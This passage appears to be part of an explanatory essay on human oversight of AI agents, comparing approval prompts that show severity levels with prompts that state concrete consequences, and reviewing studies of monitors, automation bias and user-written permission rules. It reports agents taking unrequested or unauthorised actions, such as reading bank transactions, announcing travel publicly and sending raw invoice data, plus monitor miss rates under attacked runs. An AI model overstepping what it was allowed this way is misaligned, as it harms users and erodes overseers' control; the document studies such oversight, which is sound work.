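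Refusals of harmless requests also rose, so people became readier to refuse in general, but they also became better at recognising unsafe requests. A rough calculation from the approval rates puts d′, which measures how well people tell two classes apart, at about 1.3 for the short description, 1.6 for the log and 1.8 for the Ledger.

The extra refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the Ledger, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more harmless ones than with the short description. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe approval does at least 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Real overseers would probably approve more requests, both safe and unsafe, because they would rarely see an unsafe one.

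The Ledger seemed to help least when the violation depended on a long chain of steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The numbers are small, but one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. Asking for approval earlier could shorten the chain. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Confirming the work at selected points was 13.5 per cent faster than confirming it only at the end, and 81 per cent of the participants preferred it. In (c), a question asked when the agent copied the raw rows would have needed almost no history.

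All this assumes the statements are correct. In a separate test without people, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It took a median of 24 milliseconds and made no calls to a language model, so it avoids the delay that was a problem for Codex's risk label. However, it had a complete record of what the agent did. With parts of the record missing, it flagged 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

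The monitor could also block actions by itself. With blocking on, one agent took unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. For a clear violation like (c), blocking therefore looks safer than asking a person. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to the overseer with a statement of what evidence is missing.

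### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer interface can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. Each person checked four answers using a plain record of the agent's steps and four using a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

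People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall, participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. All these differences are uncertain because so few people took part, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

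One possible cause is that the new interface put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported as complete, even when the report was wrong. The Ledger shows no verdict and doesn't rely on the agent's account, which may be why confidence matched accuracy better there. The two studies used very different tasks, though, and neither tested these features separately.

In an earlier trial by the same group, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions, although each design came with different questions. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar behaviour among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A plan to "export the report and email the auditor" would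 look reasonable in (c).

Signs of success can mislead even people who know the limits of those signs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

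A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true decline could be much smaller. If the decline is close to that fast, an overseer who has just caught a bad action may become less careful again after one harmless prompt.

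More information also takes effort to use. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people watching an agent helped it avoid manipulative web designs, but their attention narrowed and mental load rose. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise concludes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier.

### Rules written in advance

If people can judge consequences, they could perhaps decide once for each kind of consequence and skip most prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on actions that a model reviewer passed to them. The third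 wrote rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Actions beyond the request that were blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action (34 people) | 60% | 18.0 |
| Model reviewer (44 people) | 54% | 10.0 |
| Wrote rules (35 people) | 40% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The difference between the rule-writers and the model-reviewer group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

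The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions for later. People personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary one, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. Keeping the choice open was understandable, because they couldn't know this beforehand.

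This is also evidence against relying on descriptions of consequences alone. Every prompt in the study described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who were asked to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of the ones they hadn't requested. For instance, 12 of 34 let the agent read their recent bank transactions, and 7 of 34 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Since the day was simulated, no real money or privacy was at risk. People may also have wanted some of the actions they approved, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 allowed.

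### A level or a consequence

The main argument for a level is speed. An overseer can read "high" in under a second and use it to decide which prompt needs attention first. The Ledger took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, or 4.7 hours over 1,000 prompts. A level can also supply judgement that the overseer lacks. Someone who has never used version control learns little from an exact list of the commits a command would overwrite, but can understand that the company considers the action dangerous.

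An overseer can't tell from a severity label alone whether it is right. People who disagree about severity should still be able to agree that a command deletes 212 customer records, and then decide for themselves how much that matters. Stating the consequence can also suggest a remedy. The label "medium" only suggests caution, but an overseer who reads "Erases two days of unsaved edits" can see that the edits should be saved first.

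But showing a checkable consequence helps only if the overseer checks it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could produce the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they propose testing whether people notice deliberate errors. Omissions may be harder to notice than errors. A prompt could correctly show that a command deletes 212 customer records but omit that the database will also delete those customers' orders. Choosing which effects to mention is also a judgement about severity, one the overseer doesn't see being made.

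Extra reading time is a weaker objection once a classifier has removed most prompts. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 prompts, spending an extra 17 seconds on each of the 13 blocked commands would add less than four minutes in total. A company could therefore use severity levels to decide which actions a person reviews and how prominent each prompt should be, then show the consequences in the prompt to help that person decide.

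### A combined prompt for the four actions

A prompt that combined the two might look like this, with invented figures.

| Action | Level | Text | Suggested alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dependency folder | No prompt | Log entry: "Deleted downloaded packages. One command restores them." | None |
| (b) Reset with unsaved edits | Medium | "Erases two days of edits to four files. No other copy found." | Save edits, then reset |
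| (c) Invoice file | High | "You allowed summary totals only. This file contains 312 raw invoice rows. It cannot be recalled after sending." | Send totals only |
| (d) Production database | High | "Deletes 212 customers and their 1,900 orders from the live database. Could not confirm a backup." | Make a backup, then delete |

The severity level might undo some of the benefit of the text, because overseers may act on the level without reading further. They may refuse (c) because it is marked "High", or approve (b) because it is marked "Medium" and not notice that there is no other copy. "High" is also close to the verdict that the Ledger left out. Wu and colleagues recommend showing what an action will change. They hypothesize that such previews would lead to better decisions, but leave future studies to test whether they improve decisions or only confidence.

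A company could test severity levels and consequences together by adding groups to the experiment suggested for Claude Code's prompts. One group would see the plain prompt, another the level, a third the consequence and a fourth both. To check whether people understand the action or are just obeying a red label, the company should make some of the levels and consequences wrong and ask people afterwards what they thought the action would do.

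To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like the one between the log and the Ledger (32.5 against 24.2 per cent), the test would need about 460 independent decisions on unsafe requests in each group, almost four times as many as Hossain and colleagues had. If each person saw only one unsafe request, to keep such requests rare, four groups would take about 1,840 people. Anthropic's study of planted commands used 1,053 testers, so a large AI company could run a test of this size.
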